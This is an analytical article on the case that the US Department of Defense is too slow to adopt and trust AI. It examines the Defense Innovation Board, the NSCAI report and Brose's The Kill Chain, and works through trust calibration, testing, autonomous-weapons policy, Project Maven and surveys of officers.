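# The argument that the military is too slow to adopt and trust AI

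## Who argues that the military is too slow to adopt AI, and what is their case?

Since 2016, some American officials, technology executives and writers have argued that the US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) is adopting artificial intelligence (AI) so slowly that the United States could lose its military lead to China. Armed forces use AI to pick out objects in drone video, sort intelligence reports, schedule repairs and help choose targets. Much of the public debate about these uses is about the risks of moving too fast, such as software mistaking a civilian for a fighter or soldiers accepting a machine's answer without checking it. These advocates think delay is the greater danger. They belong to no common organisation, and "adoption-first camp" is only a descriptive label for them.

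Their case combines two claims. The first is that the Pentagon and Congress buy and field AI too slowly. The second is that operators, the service members who use an AI system or act on its output, trust it too little. Either could be true without the other, since a tool that soldiers would gladly use may spend six years in procurement, and one that arrives on time may go unused because nobody trusts it.

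### Too little trust and too much

Calibrated trust means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the given conditions warrants. Under-trust is relying on it less than that, and over-trust is relying on it more.

In an invented example, an analyst working alone correctly identifies 80 of every 100 objects in aerial images, whatever the weather. A software tool gets 90 right in the conditions its makers tested it for, but 55 in snow. An analyst who under-trusts the tool and always ignores it gets 10 fewer right per 100 in the tested conditions than the tool would. An analyst who over-trusts it and always follows it gets 25 fewer right per 100 in snow than they would alone. An analyst with calibrated trust follows the tool in the tested conditions and ignores it in snow, getting 90 right in the first case and 80 in the second.

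Whether it is better to always follow the tool or always ignore it depends on how often it snows. If a share *s* of the images shows snow, always following the tool gains 10(1 − *s*) correct calls per 100 and loses 25*s*, compared with always ignoring it. The gains exceed the losses only if *s* is below 10/35, or about 29 percent. Showing that troops trust a tool too little therefore requires knowing both its test score and how often they will use it outside the test conditions.

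An analyst whose unit never received the tool would also miss 10 calls per 100 in the tested conditions, for reasons unrelated to trust. The result would look the same as under-trust to an outside observer, but teaching the analyst to trust machines would not fix it.

### Who makes the case

The case rests mainly on the work of two official panels and on one book. The Defense Innovation Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, was set up in 2016 and chaired in its early years by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its members toured dozens of military sites and talked with hundreds of service members. By autumn 2016 they were urging the Pentagon to treat computer science as a core skill and to set up a central office for AI. Schmidt's 2018 testimony to the House Armed Services Committee, *Statement of Dr. Eric Schmidt*, is the fullest early statement of the case.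 He blamed inertia, by which he meant rules and habits that stop good ideas from spreading. The board later drafted ethics principles for military AI, and the Pentagon merged it with another advisory board in 2026.

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. Schmidt also chaired this commission, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, as vice chair. Congress and the executive branch nominated its 15 commissioners, who worked in a bipartisan way and reached consensus on the text of their final report, according to its *Preface*. They issued the 756-page report on 1 March 2021. The commissioners blamed slow adoption on a long list of obstacles and said the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies should be "AI-ready" by 2025.

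The deadline for becoming AI-ready is vaguer than it sounds. *AI and Warfare*, the summary of the third chapter of NSCAI's report, defines an AI-ready department as one whose service members have basic digital literacy and access to the infrastructure and software they need to use AI throughout training, exercises and operations. The definition sets no figure for how reliable the systems should be or how far anyone should rely on them.

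Christian Brose made the argument for a general audience in his book *The Kill Chain* (2020). He had been staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee under John McCain, and when the book came out he was an executive at Anduril, which makes autonomous weapons and surveillance systems. Brose blames incentives, arguing that the Pentagon, its contractors and Congress all do what the present system rewards.

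### The shared argument

The three sources differ in emphasis, but the same four premises run through all of them:

1. Rival states, China above all, are adopting military AI.
2. The side that decides and acts faster wins.
3. The technology already exists, much of it on the commercial market.
4. American institutions block it.

The conclusion is that the United States should adopt AI faster and accept more risk in doing so.

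**Rivals.** Much of the evidence for this premise concerns China's technological power rather than its military. In *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, Schmidt and Work call China an AI peer in many areas and a leader in some applications, and they take seriously its ambition to overtake the United States within a decade. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* says the U.S. armed forces' technical advantage "could be lost within the next decade" unless they adopt AI faster.

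Schmidt (2021) gave more specific military evidence in *Emerging Technologies and Defense*, his testimony to the Senate a week before the final report appeared. He pointed to Chinese investment in drone swarms that could challenge the US Navy, Chinese trials of algorithms in military games, and Russia's plans to automate a substantial part of its military systems. He also cited Azerbaijan's victories in Nagorno-Karabakh with drones and loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target. Most of that list consists of plans and experiments. The one battlefield case shows what drones can do to tanks and air defences, but it offers little evidence on whether China has given its troops AI any faster than the United States has. A country can be strong in commercial AI and still have a military that is slow to adopt it, which is how the camp itself describes the United States.

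Brose's main subject is speed. The kill chain of his title is the process of understanding a situation, deciding what to do, and acting on a target. He argues that a side wins by completing its own chain faster and breaking the enemy's, and that ships, aircraft and tanks matter only for what they add to the chain. He says the United States spent decades buying small numbers of very expensive machines that share information badly, while China built weapons to find and destroy those machines. He wants large numbers of cheaper, more autonomous systems on a common network.

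NSCAI explains that data now usually passes in series from a sensor, through several people, to a weapon. AI would take over some of the steps in between, and more advanced versions would link many sensors and weapons in a web so they could share data. Schmidt told the senators that AI would cut the time for some decisions from minutes to seconds, and that unaided humans could not defend against drone swarms or AI-enabled cyber attacks.

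Brose's most striking evidence is his report that over the previous decade the American side lost almost every war game it played against China. The games are classified, so outsiders cannot check this claim or examine the scenarios, the assumptions about how well each side's weapons work, or the rules for deciding who won. Designers also often build such games to expose weaknesses, which makes them poor forecasts. Even taken at face value, the losses do not show that slow adoption of AI was the cause, because air bases within easy range of Chinese rockets or a shortage of missiles could produce the same result.

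Two reviewers of the book, the retired Marine colonel T. X. Hammes and Justin Lynch, object that Brose equates fast targeting with winning wars. The war in Afghanistan supports their objection, since American forces grew very good at finding and striking targets and the Taliban still took the country. A fast kill chain probably matters most in the war Brose has in mind, a clash of fleets and missiles in the western Pacific, and less where endurance, industry or politics decides the outcome. The objection applies somewhat less to the commission's version of the argument, because the commissioners wrote that even with good technology, the military would be at a disadvantage without new concepts for using it.

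**Available technology.** Schmidt advised in 2021 that when companies already sell technology the military needs, the military should "buy more of it." He had argued in 2018 that the Pentagon could wait for a perfect answer when it led the world in nuclear weapons, stealth and precision weapons. But private companies now develop the most important technologies, and America's competitors can buy them too, so the advantage goes to whoever adopts them first. For this reason, he said the Pentagon has an "innovation adoption problem" rather than a shortage of innovation.

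Schmidt's own testimony limits this premise. AI systems learn from labelled data, and in 2018 he complained that the Pentagon collected huge quantities of data but did little to label or structure it. Companies can sell the software, but much of the data needed to make it work on military problems can come only from the Pentagon. A 2026 paper from the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, on how fast military AI can spread predicts that a total war with China would remove most of the political and bureaucratic barriers, but that some technical and industrial problems would remain even with abundant money. The premise looks strongest for software that helps intelligence analysts, which is where Schmidt wanted the Pentagon to start.

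The camp offers the most support for its premise about institutions. Schmidt said that each mistake produces a new rule, that nobody removes the old ones, and that officials learn that a successful risk earns them little while a failed one can end a career. He singled out the requirements process, in which the Pentagon specifies what a system must do before anyone builds it. This can take years, and he said software is usually out of date within two. The budget makes the problem worse. Congress votes money in categories, known as "colours of money", and a software team may need to move funds between testing and fielding within weeks, but the rules work in fiscal years. In 2021 Schmidt added that a planning system from the 1960s pays for basic research and finished weapons but leaves too little flexible money for the prototypes and experiments in between.

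He cited an Air Force software unit called Kessel Run as an example of both the promise and the problem. More than 70 airmen had trained with a private company and were releasing new features every week, work that used to take years. Yet the unit had no permanent posts and most of the airmen were on temporary assignments, so the Pentagon had no regular way to sustain its success.

The final report lists more obstacles. The War Zone's *U.S. ‘Not Prepared To Defend Or Compete’ With China On AI* (2021) quotes its central passage, in which the commissioners describe a department that thinks in terms of ships, planes and tanks and still spends mainly on systems from the industrial age and the Cold War. They say the data that machine learning needs is "stovepiped, messy, or often discarded", and that development and purchasing follow a rigid sequence, which prevents the early and repeated testing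 that AI requires. They call the shortage of digital talent the greatest impediment to being AI-ready by 2025.

Schmidt's most interesting argument in 2018 was that the Pentagon, which many critics call risk-averse, took enormous risks and moved them from headquarters to the battlefield, where troops wait years for current technology. An official who delays a tool for another round of review never sees the harm the delay causes, because it falls on a soldier using older equipment. Reviewers who count only the harms of new systems will miss it too. But the argument assumes that the delayed tool works where the soldier will use it. In the invented example, a headquarters that rushes the tool to a snowbound unit also moves risk onto the battlefield, and the risk is greater, with 25 bad calls per 100 instead of 10.

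### Where the operators come in

Three of the four premises concern rival states, the commercial market, and the Pentagon and Congress. Only the fourth, about speed, involves operators, because AI can speed up the kill chain only if people rely on it. A machine that finds a target in seconds saves little time if the officer on duty spends ten minutes checking its work.

Schmidt and the commissioners mostly warned that troops would distrust bad AI systems, not good ones. NSCAI argued that if AI systems routinely fail to work as designed, leaders will not adopt them and operators will not use them. Schmidt told the Senate that rushing would be counterproductive if it made service members lose confidence in AI. An operator who stops using a tool because it keeps failing has calibrated trust and should not be persuaded to keep using it. The commission's remedy was to make systems reliable and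 demonstrate that reliability, a condition it called "justified confidence".

Schmidt and the commissioners argued at length, drawing on long experience with the Pentagon, that institutions are slow to adopt AI. The claim that operators trust AI too little is less well supported, and is closer to an assumption about what will happen once the tools arrive.

### Culture or incentives

People in this camp disagree about why institutions are slow. The board blames culture. Schmidt told Congress that most defenders of the status quo sincerely want to protect institutions they hold dear, and that this produces a department that values compliance over results. The board returned to the subject under a later chairman, Michael Bloomberg, in a study it began in October 2023 and presented in January 2024. According to WeSalute, a news site for the military community, the members sorted the barriers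 to innovation into seven kinds (security, acquisition, information technology, human capital, culture, data and partnerships) and made 17 recommendations.

Brose thinks that change depends on incentives. If people in the Pentagon, industry and Congress behave sensibly given what the system rewards, appeals to boldness won't change much, but new money might. He proposes setting aside 5 percent of the defence budget for new kinds of capability. At the time, that would have been roughly $35 billion a year, enough to persuade companies and investors that the Pentagon was a serious customer.

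The two positions are closer than their labels suggest. Schmidt said that officials gain little from success and suffer badly for failure, which is a description of incentives, although he called the outcome a culture. He also told the committee that people at every level had named fear of censure by Congress as a major reason for clinging to procedure. Hammes criticises Brose's book for offering no way to change the incentives of Congress. Legislators protect existing programmes partly because those programmes employ their voters, and the same legislators would have to vote for the 5 percent.

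Schmidt has not settled on one main cause of the slow adoption. In 2018 he called the requirements process the single greatest barrier to rapid progress. In February 2021 he told the Senate that leadership was "the critical variable". A week later he and Work named the lack of skilled people as the single greatest inhibitor. The obstacles may reinforce one another, and the commissioners presented their recommendations as a package that the government must adopt as a whole. But a reformer who could fix only one obstacle would not learn from these texts which to choose.

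### The advocates' commercial interests

Several of the people who make this case stood to gain if the Pentagon took their advice. Brose worked for Anduril, which sells the kind of systems his book recommends. Schmidt, a technology executive and investor, still sat on the board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, when he testified in 2018 that any military without department-wide cloud computing "isn't serious about winning future conflicts". NSCAI's own list of commissioners places Andy Jassy at Amazon Web Services, a leading seller of cloud computing, and Gilman Louie at the investment firm Alsop Louie Partners. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* places other members at Oracle, Microsoft and Google Cloud. Schmidt asked the Senate to raise the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development from about $1.5 billion to at least $8 billion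 by 2025.

The advocates have partly answered the concern about conflicts of interest. Schmidt disclosed his Alphabet seat in the 2018 testimony and said that he spoke as a private citizen. The NSCAI commissioners stressed their openness, citing about 15 hours of public deliberation, more than 700 pages of drafts posted for comment and more than 2,500 pages released under freedom of information requests. Schmidt and Work also presented the business members' background as a qualification, saying that these members were frustrated with the government because they knew large institutions could adopt AI. These answers help readers see where the advice came from, but they do not remove the conflict of interest, because sincere and well-informed advisers can still have a financial interest in what they recommend.

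The conflict of interest casts the most doubt on the claim that the technology is ready to buy, because that claim relies on the judgement of people whose companies make it. The claim that institutions stand in the way has support from outside the camp. The Carnegie Endowment researchers, who doubt that the military can change quickly in peacetime, blame entrenched culture, slow political and bureaucratic processes and a weakened industrial base. CNAS (2020), another Washington think tank, found that the Pentagon had struggled to put its written AI policies into action, partly because it lacked skilled employees.

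## How do they propose to build trust in military AI?

NSCAI's answer to distrust was "justified confidence", or trust based on evidence. *Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems*, which summarizes the seventh chapter of the commission's final report, warns that systems that keep failing would lose the support of leaders, operators, Congress and the public.

The commissioners took the term from an international engineering standard. Under that standard, people need grounds for confidence before they depend on a system, and stronger grounds the more they depend on it. A tool that predicts when a truck needs new brakes can therefore enter service on weaker evidence than one that proposes targets.

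The commissioners wrote that people are prone to trusting machines both too much and too little, depending on context. A campaign to raise everyone's trust would therefore help some operators and harm others.

### The commission's five areas

The recommendations cover robustness, teamwork between people and AI, testing, leadership and accountability.

On robustness, the commissioners worried that AI systems are often brittle at the limits of their competence, and that those limits are hard to predict. They wanted more research on security and on making systems easier to interpret, so that users could tell when one was malfunctioning. They also wanted designs that keep a failure from spreading, with components that check the data they receive and pass on. Labels could state the narrow task for which engineers had built and tested a system. These measures would help operators even if the software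 got no more accurate. In the invented example of the image-recognition tool, a warning that it had not been tested on snowy scenes would tell the analyst when to ignore its results.

To improve teamwork between people and machines, NSCAI proposed a long-term research programme in the national security laboratories, clearer policies on human roles, and continuing training. Researchers would measure how people and machines perform together, and work out how each should recognise when to hand over control. Separate scores for the person and the machine are a poor guide to their joint performance. Suppose an analyst gets 80 of 100 images right, a tool gets 90, and their mistakes are unrelated. The pair would get 98 right if the analyst always picked the correct answer when the two disagreed, but only 72, fewer than either alone, if the analyst always picked the wrong one.

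The commissioners wanted a full-time senior official for responsible AI in every national security agency and every branch of the armed forces. Only the Pentagon had a dedicated lead at the time, and staff elsewhere mostly did the work as part-time volunteers. These officials would oversee training and shape purchasing, so their effect on operators would be indirect. In a January 2021 draft of its final report, NSCAI proposed a role closer to the battlefield, an "AI Operational Advocate" on the staff of each combatant command. These commands are the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyber. Like a military lawyer, the advocate would advise the commander, explaining what the AI systems could and could not do and pointing out when staff were misusing them.

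Accountability would require audits, reviews of the riskiest systems, ways for staff to raise concerns, and systems that record their own performance. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, argues that an audit trail supplies evidence for holding commanders to account and does not excuse them. He adds that the laws of war require commanders to reasonably foresee what a weapon will do, so they must not use a system they cannot reliably understand in the setting at hand. An officer who knows that investigators will read the log may be more likely to check the machine's advice, but also more likely to follow it, because overriding a correct recommendation would look bad afterwards.

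### Testing software that keeps changing

The remaining area is testing and evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV), the checks that a system meets its specification and works in use. The commissioners said the Pentagon needed "an entirely new type of TEVV" because its methods for older equipment were not enough for AI.

A test before fielding shows only how one version of a system performs in one set of conditions. Engineers then retrain the model, units take it to new places, and enemies change their camouflage. The Defense Innovation Board's *Campaign for an AI Ready Force* likewise argues that AI is not finished when it leaves development and has to operate in real settings to improve. The board wanted staff to check daily whether each application's data were still valid and whether its algorithm needed retraining.

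Frequent updates are hard to test because it takes many trials to show that failures are rare. To be 95 percent confident that a system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, testers need about 3,000 trials in a row without a failure, since a system that failed once in 1,000 uses would still have about a 5 percent chance of passing them all. Those trials must also resemble real use. If an update changes how the model behaves, the old results become weaker evidence of how reliable it is, and no unit could stage 3,000 live trials for every weekly release.

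Continuous testing relies heavily on simulation and automation. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence recommended making test tools available across the Pentagon and building test ranges that combine real equipment, people in simulators and fully simulated forces. Testers would work throughout development, and instruments built into the system would keep checking it after it was fielded. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the government's measurement agency, would supply common standards and metrics.

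Other organisations have since taken up the idea. The National Academies, which advise the government on science, drew on the commission's argument in a study requested by the Air Force. They noted that companies had developed their own tests for products such as chatbots and self-driving cars, but that military systems are more complex and their failures more serious. The Federation of American Scientists' *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking* proposes shared tasks and metrics for comparing models and finding their weaknesses. McNamara, Modigliani and Nurkin (2025), who want faster buying, also recommend modern test facilities in *Atlantic Council Commission on Software-Defined Warfare*, along with an end to all restrictions on software funding.

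Monitoring in the field can detect unusual data or a crashed component, but it can count wrong answers only if someone finds out the right ones. More money will not easily remove this limit. A mechanic who opens an engine learns whether the software predicted the fault correctly. After an air strike, it may take months to find out who was in the building, and it may never be known.

### Engineers beside operators

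The camp also expects trust to grow through familiarity. In the draft report, NSCAI proposed integrated teams of engineers, operators and subject specialists, because users' feedback would improve both the software and their confidence in it. Each combatant command would have its own software team, with smaller groups of developers deployed forward alongside units. AFCEA, an association for military communications, reported that the teams would find, adapt and field applications and manage them throughout their life cycle.

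The commissioners cited the Air Force's software factories, such as Kessel Run, and the Army's tactical data teams as examples. Striveworks, a small company, ran the data teams under contract, sending three to six people into the field to build AI tools for problems units were facing. According to the draft, this approach cut the time contractors needed to understand a problem and deliver something useful, and it increased support for AI among the people involved. The commissioners based these claims on their own conversations in November 2020 and gave no measurements. Support is also different from calibrated trust, because operators who helped build a tool may know its faults better than anyone or may be too fond of it to judge it well.

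Training would address part of that problem. The draft recommended teaching junior leaders how to collect and manage data, how developers build and maintain AI, and how to reason with probabilities. An officer with this training would know to ask what conditions a tool was tested under. The commissioners also wanted AI in major war games and exercises, so that operators could use it repeatedly while it was early in development, report its faults and learn when to rely on it.

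The Defense Innovation Board advised starting with mature systems in low-risk work, such as predicting when equipment will need repair or helping after disasters. Success there would build commanders' trust, and published case studies would build "trust and demand". This is a sensible way to learn how to run an AI project, but a good record in maintenance is weak evidence about targeting, where the data are worse and an enemy is trying to fool the system. Case studies will also mislead if the Pentagon publishes only the successes.

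*Trust in AI*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, also emphasises people, arguing that technical reliability alone cannot build trust and that command structures, culture and leadership must change too. CNAS (2025) likewise recommends placing operators with developers early and involving testers throughout, which helps prevent a team from growing too attached to its own product.

### Ethics rules as an aid to adoption

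In October 2019 the Defense Innovation Board proposed five principles for all military AI, in combat and outside it. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* can be put briefly as follows:

- **Responsible:** people exercise appropriate judgement and remain responsible for how they develop and use AI, and for the results.
- **Equitable:** the Pentagon takes deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would harm people.
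- **Traceable:** technical experts understand the systems and can audit their data, design and methods.
- **Reliable:** each system has a well-defined use, and testers check its safety and security for that use throughout its life.
- **Governable:** systems can detect and avoid unintended harm, and people or automatic controls can shut down one that misbehaves.

The board spent 15 months developing the principles, consulted more than 100 experts and tested the principles in a classified session and a tabletop exercise. The U.S. Army's *DOD adopts 5 principles of artificial intelligence ethics* reports that in 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles based on the board's proposal.

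The supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* argues that responsible development builds trust both among the public and within the Pentagon, where it helps staff adopt AI effectively. The board presented the principles as an aid to adoption and said they were not meant to restrict the Pentagon's capabilities. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board Lays Out 5 Key Principles for Ethical AI* (2019) describes them as partly an attempt to reassure potential partners in Silicon Valley. Google had decided in 2018 not to renew its contract for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to recognise objects in drone video, after employees protested.

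Rules could also speed adoption by sorting uses by risk. The Defense Innovation Board wanted a classification that would encourage rapid adoption of mature technology in low-risk work and require more scrutiny elsewhere. A maintenance office, for example, would not have to wait for a review meant for weapons.

The board used the Navy's nuclear reactors as its model of a safe technology. They had run for more than 6,900 reactor-years without an accident or a release of radioactivity that harmed health or marine life. This record shows that the Pentagon can operate dangerous machines safely, but not that it can do so quickly or with machines whose behaviour changes at every update.

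The principles also don't specify how far an operator should rely on a particular system. "Appropriate" judgement could mean approving every shot or approving a mission lasting hours. Five years after the Pentagon adopted its principles, CNAS was still recommending rigorous, testable measures of whether systems complied with them.

### Limits on autonomous weapons and nuclear launch

NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare* endorses the Pentagon's policy that decisions to take human life in war must involve human judgement, even when a weapon selects and attacks targets by itself. A person must authorise an attack on a target or group of targets, but the weapon may then complete the remaining steps without further approval. How often a person must step in depends on how uncertain the system's behaviour is, how large the threat is and how much time there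 is. A weapon that operates for a long period in a city may need more frequent authorisation than one underwater or in space, where the surroundings change less and there are fewer civilians. The commissioners rejected a rule requiring approval for every step, arguing that it might lead commanders to return to unguided weapons that kill more bystanders.

They propose a firmer limit on AI's role in using nuclear weapons. NSCAI urged the United States to declare publicly that only people may authorise nuclear use and to seek the same commitment from Russia and China, though AI could still help with early warning.

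The commissioners opposed a global ban on autonomous weapons. They argued that states could not agree on a definition or verify compliance, and that Russia and China would probably make empty promises. In Lincoln Daily News' *U.S. commission cites 'moral imperative' to explore AI weapons*, a Reuters story from January 2021, Mary Wareham of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots replies that focusing on competition with those countries encourages arms races. Just Security's *Adding AI to Autonomous Weapons* calls for strict limits on the types of weapon and the situations in which forces may use them, and for people to be able to supervise the weapons, intervene and switch them off. Both sides accept that autonomous weapons need more human control in cities than on the open sea, but they disagree on whether binding rules or military judgement should determine how much.

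NSCAI judged that the Pentagon's existing procedures could ensure that the United States fields safe and reliable autonomous weapons. It pointed to a 2012 directive that requires senior approval before development and again before fielding, and new tests after changes to how a weapon operates. But in its chapter on testing, it said that traditional testing could not provide the assurances AI needs. These claims are consistent only if the Pentagon makes the improvements the commission recommended.

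### Brose's standard: better than people under stress

Brose argues in *The Kill Chain* that commanders can come to trust intelligent machines by training with them and testing them. A machine meets his standard if it makes better decisions than people make under the stress of combat, even if it still makes mistakes. Robert Work, the commission's vice chair, similarly claimed that autonomous weapons would make fewer mistakes than humans and so cause fewer casualties, according to *Autonomous Weapons Gain Support*.

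Comparing a machine's errors with people's is a fair starting point, because people make terrible mistakes in combat. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The ship's computers had recorded the plane climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending as if to attack. If a military refused a machine that made fewer such errors than people do, simply because it made some, more people would die.

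But a machine can have a lower average error rate than human crews and still be less safe. Suppose 100 crews each make one decision a day and err independently 5 percent of the time. They would make about five mistakes a day and almost never more than 15. Now suppose 100 machines run identical software that works perfectly on 97 days out of 100 and gets every decision wrong on the other three. The machines average only three mistakes a day, but they make them 100 at a time. An enemy who discovered what caused the bad days could try to cause more of them, and the average from peacetime tests would no longer apply. Human errors can also cluster, when crews share bad intelligence or poor training, so the comparison has to include the worst days for both crews and machines.

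Faster decisions can also lead to more mistakes, even at a lower error rate. If machines cut the error rate from 5 percent to 3 percent but let a force make 1,000 decisions in the time it once took to make 100, the number of mistakes rises from 5 to 30. The force may also win sooner, so the error rate alone is not enough to judge whether the added speed is worth the extra mistakes.

The comparison also needs data on people doing the same task, with the same images, time limits and stress. Combat records are a poor source because investigators miss unreported mistakes, and exercises only partly reproduce the fear and fatigue of battle. The Defense Innovation Board recommended measuring AI against human performance, which would be a necessary first step. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* adds that a system is reliable only for a particular task and user. For example, beating a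 tired crew at spotting ships at sea does not justify trusting a machine as much over a crowded street.

### Taking risks before the evidence is complete

NSCAI told senior officials to "accept higher uncertainty and risk in pursuing new technologies" in its chapter on warfare, but in its chapter on confidence it wanted evidence before anyone depended on a system. These demands are compatible as long as the risk is financial, because an official can pay for ten prototypes, expecting seven to fail, without asking any soldier to rely on them.

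When a promising tool needs field use to improve and to show whether it works, somebody must use it before the evidence is complete. A unit can reduce the danger by running the tool alongside its normal procedure and recording the tool's answers without acting on them. This trial produces the comparison with people that Brose's standard requires, but until it ends, the unit gains none of the speed it adopted the tool for. The commissioners offered no general rule for when to end such a trial and left operators and commanders to judge how much confidence was enough in the circumstances.

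## Is distrust what slows adoption, and do soldiers trust AI too little?

Slow uptake of military AI could come from procurement and budget rules, from poor data and computing infrastructure, or from operators who distrust the tools. If the rules are to blame, units ask for a tool and do not get it. If poor data or infrastructure is to blame, the tool arrives but works badly or improves slowly. Distrust is the likely cause only when operators have a tool that works well in their own conditions but do not use it. The public record contains good examples of the first two situations and hardly any of the third.

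### Rules, data and distrust

Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan ran Project Maven for two years and then led the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. In August 2019 he blamed Maven's slow progress on the lack of a shared cloud computing system, according to the trade news site Breaking Defense. His team was not getting enough data and could not update the software often enough. A lack of funds that fiscal year held up his centre's next big project, AI to speed up artillery and air support. Special operations troops, meanwhile, were "pounding the tables" for Maven's tools and offering to find the faults themselves.

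Shanahan had a reason to emphasize funding, because Congress had not yet approved his $268 million request. Special operators may also be more eager than most troops to try unfinished equipment. But soldiers who demand a tool despite its flaws are not slowing its adoption.

Some of the distrust lies with the officials who approve equipment, and it delays AI tools before any soldier sees them. In Breaking Defense's *The Art of Command, The Science of AI*, Ryan Close, a director at the Army's night vision laboratory, said that the people who certify systems as safe hesitate to accept risk unless they understand every contingency. He said nobody can test AI for every contingency on a limited budget and schedule, so the Army might have to relax some of its testing rules to field systems sooner.

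Other evidence suggests that the way headquarters work slows adoption. RUSI concluded from the research literature and interviews with experts and users that trust is hardest to build at the level of the whole organisation. Its paper followed up earlier work by QinetiQ, a defence technology company. According to a report republished by The Republic of Agora (2025), the Pentagon had no methodical effort to develop and test new ways of fighting with emerging technology. A headquarters that keeps every old approval step will gain little from faster software, however much its officers trust the software.

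Anthony King interviewed 123 insiders from the American, British and Israeli armed forces and the technology companies around them for his book *AI, Automation, and War*. Jacobin's review, *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation*, says King found that AI is not replacing people. Armed forces use it to support decisions in planning, targeting and cyber operations, mainly by helping them understand a situation. A person therefore still decides whether to act on the software's output. However, these interviews are better evidence of what the tools are for than of how often analysts wrongly ignore them.

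Distrust could still become the main obstacle later. While few units have good tools, few operators get the chance to reject one.

### Project Maven's early record

Maven's software had its first field trial in December 2017, when it helped analysts in the Middle East identify objects in video from a small drone. After a few days it was identifying people, cars and types of building correctly about 60 percent of the time. Just over a week into the trial, after several updates, its accuracy was about 80 percent, according to Government Executive's *The Pentagon’s New Artificial Intelligence Is Already Hunting Terrorists* (2017).

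In August 2019 General Mike Holmes, head of the Air Force's Air Combat Command, said he was not ready to rely on Maven. His command oversaw the drone programme and the centres that process its video. He compared the software to a three-year-old learning to recognise cars on an iPad, with a parent still checking the answers. Breaking Defense's *Air Combat Commander Doesn’t Trust Project Maven’s Artificial Intelligence — Yet* (2019) presents his remarks as an example of the scepticism that has long been one of the greatest obstacles to military AI.

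Holmes is a weak example of that scepticism. Defense One's *Project Maven Is Just the Beginning of the Military's Use of AI* (2018) reported that he was among the first senior officers to defend Maven in public after Google said it would leave the project, and that he called for more military AI. In 2019 he pointed out that the Air Force already relied on AI to predict maintenance, a use that commercial airlines had tested well. According to a fuller account of those remarks on a George Washington University site, he also said his people were starting to use the image tools. He was not yet confident in letting the tools run "without a person following through on it", but he expected that to come.

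The software's accuracy at the time is uncertain. Breaking Defense later wrote that Shanahan had admitted the early versions were right a little more than half the time. But in the site's original report, Shanahan said the first version had delivered "50 to 60 percent" of the ultimate goal. That figure measures progress, and a tool could be halfway to its goal while labelling 80 percent of objects correctly. Both figures describe early versions, and the software had been through many monthly updates by the time Holmes spoke.

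Given these numbers, Holmes's caution looks sound. At 80 percent accuracy, one label in five is wrong. That may be good enough for an analyst searching hours of video, a use that intelligence officials were enthusiastic about, but it is much less acceptable for a commander deciding what to strike. Breaking Defense reported that Brigadier General Richard Ross Coffman, who led the Army's work on future armoured vehicles, wanted machines to be at least as good as people and said that human gunners scanning for targets find 80 to 85 percent of them. Gunnery is a different task, so the two rates are not directly comparable, but they give no reason to think that officers were ignoring a machine far better than their own people.

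Another Air Force algorithm shows why a person needs to check the answers. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* describes an experiment in which a targeting program was right only 25 percent of the time while reporting 90 percent confidence. An operator who believed the confidence score would have accepted three wrong answers for every right one. Developers also have far fewer pictures of Russian or Chinese missile launchers than of pedestrians, so training is hardest for some of the targets that matter most.

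Usage figures alone can't show whether operators trust a tool too little, because the same number of overrides can be right or excessive depending on which of the tool's answers were wrong. Suppose an analyst overrides a tool on 30 of every 100 images. If the tool is wrong on exactly those 30, the analyst is relying on it perfectly, but if it is wrong on only five of the 100, the analyst is rejecting at least 25 correct answers.

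High use is just as hard to interpret. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin note in *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using the Maven Smart System, matched with 20 people the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Soldiers clearly adopted Maven, but the comparison doesn't show whether they checked it enough.

### What officers say about trust

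The best-known survey of troops' trust in machines was about drones flown by human pilots, not AI. Macdonald and Schneider (2018), in *Trust, Confidence, and the Future of Warfare*, describe surveying about 450 American service members who direct air strikes from the ground or observe for them. The survey ran in 2014 and early 2015 and used a snowball sample, in which participants help recruit others, so the respondents may not represent the whole profession. They chose between drones and aircraft with a pilot on board in a range of scenarios, and tended to prefer the pilot on board when ground troops were under fire.

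Macdonald and Schneider distinguish confidence, the belief that an aircraft can do the job, from trust, the willingness to use it. Drones carried out only about 20 percent of the strikes that the average respondent had controlled. Respondents with more drone experience favoured drones slightly more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The survey did not test whether the preferences were correct, and some may have been. Drone pilots had a narrow "soda straw" view of the battlefield (CNAS 2018), which is a handicap when friendly and enemy troops are close together.

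Jon Askonas and Colby Howard objected in War on the Rocks that many respondents might never have called in a drone strike. They also cited the battle for Raqqa in Syria, where a unit commander described endless demand for armed drones even though other aircraft were available. The battle came after the survey and involved different people, so attitudes may have changed. Still, a prediction of drone use at Raqqa based on the survey would have been too low.

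Research on AI itself came later. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko ran two survey experiments with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. He used convenience samples (people he could easily reach), so the results may not hold for the armed forces as a whole.

In the first, from *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko 2023), five groups of officers read different scenarios and rated their trust in the technology and their support for it from one to five. A baseline group got no details about what the AI decided or who oversaw it. Trust was 18.8 percent below the baseline when machines oversaw AI used for strategic decisions, and 10.5 percent below it when humans did. When machines oversaw AI used for battlefield decisions, officers supported the technology more than they trusted it. Lushenko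 considers this mismatch a serious problem. The mismatch also weakens the claim that distrust blocks adoption, because these officers were willing to adopt systems they distrusted.

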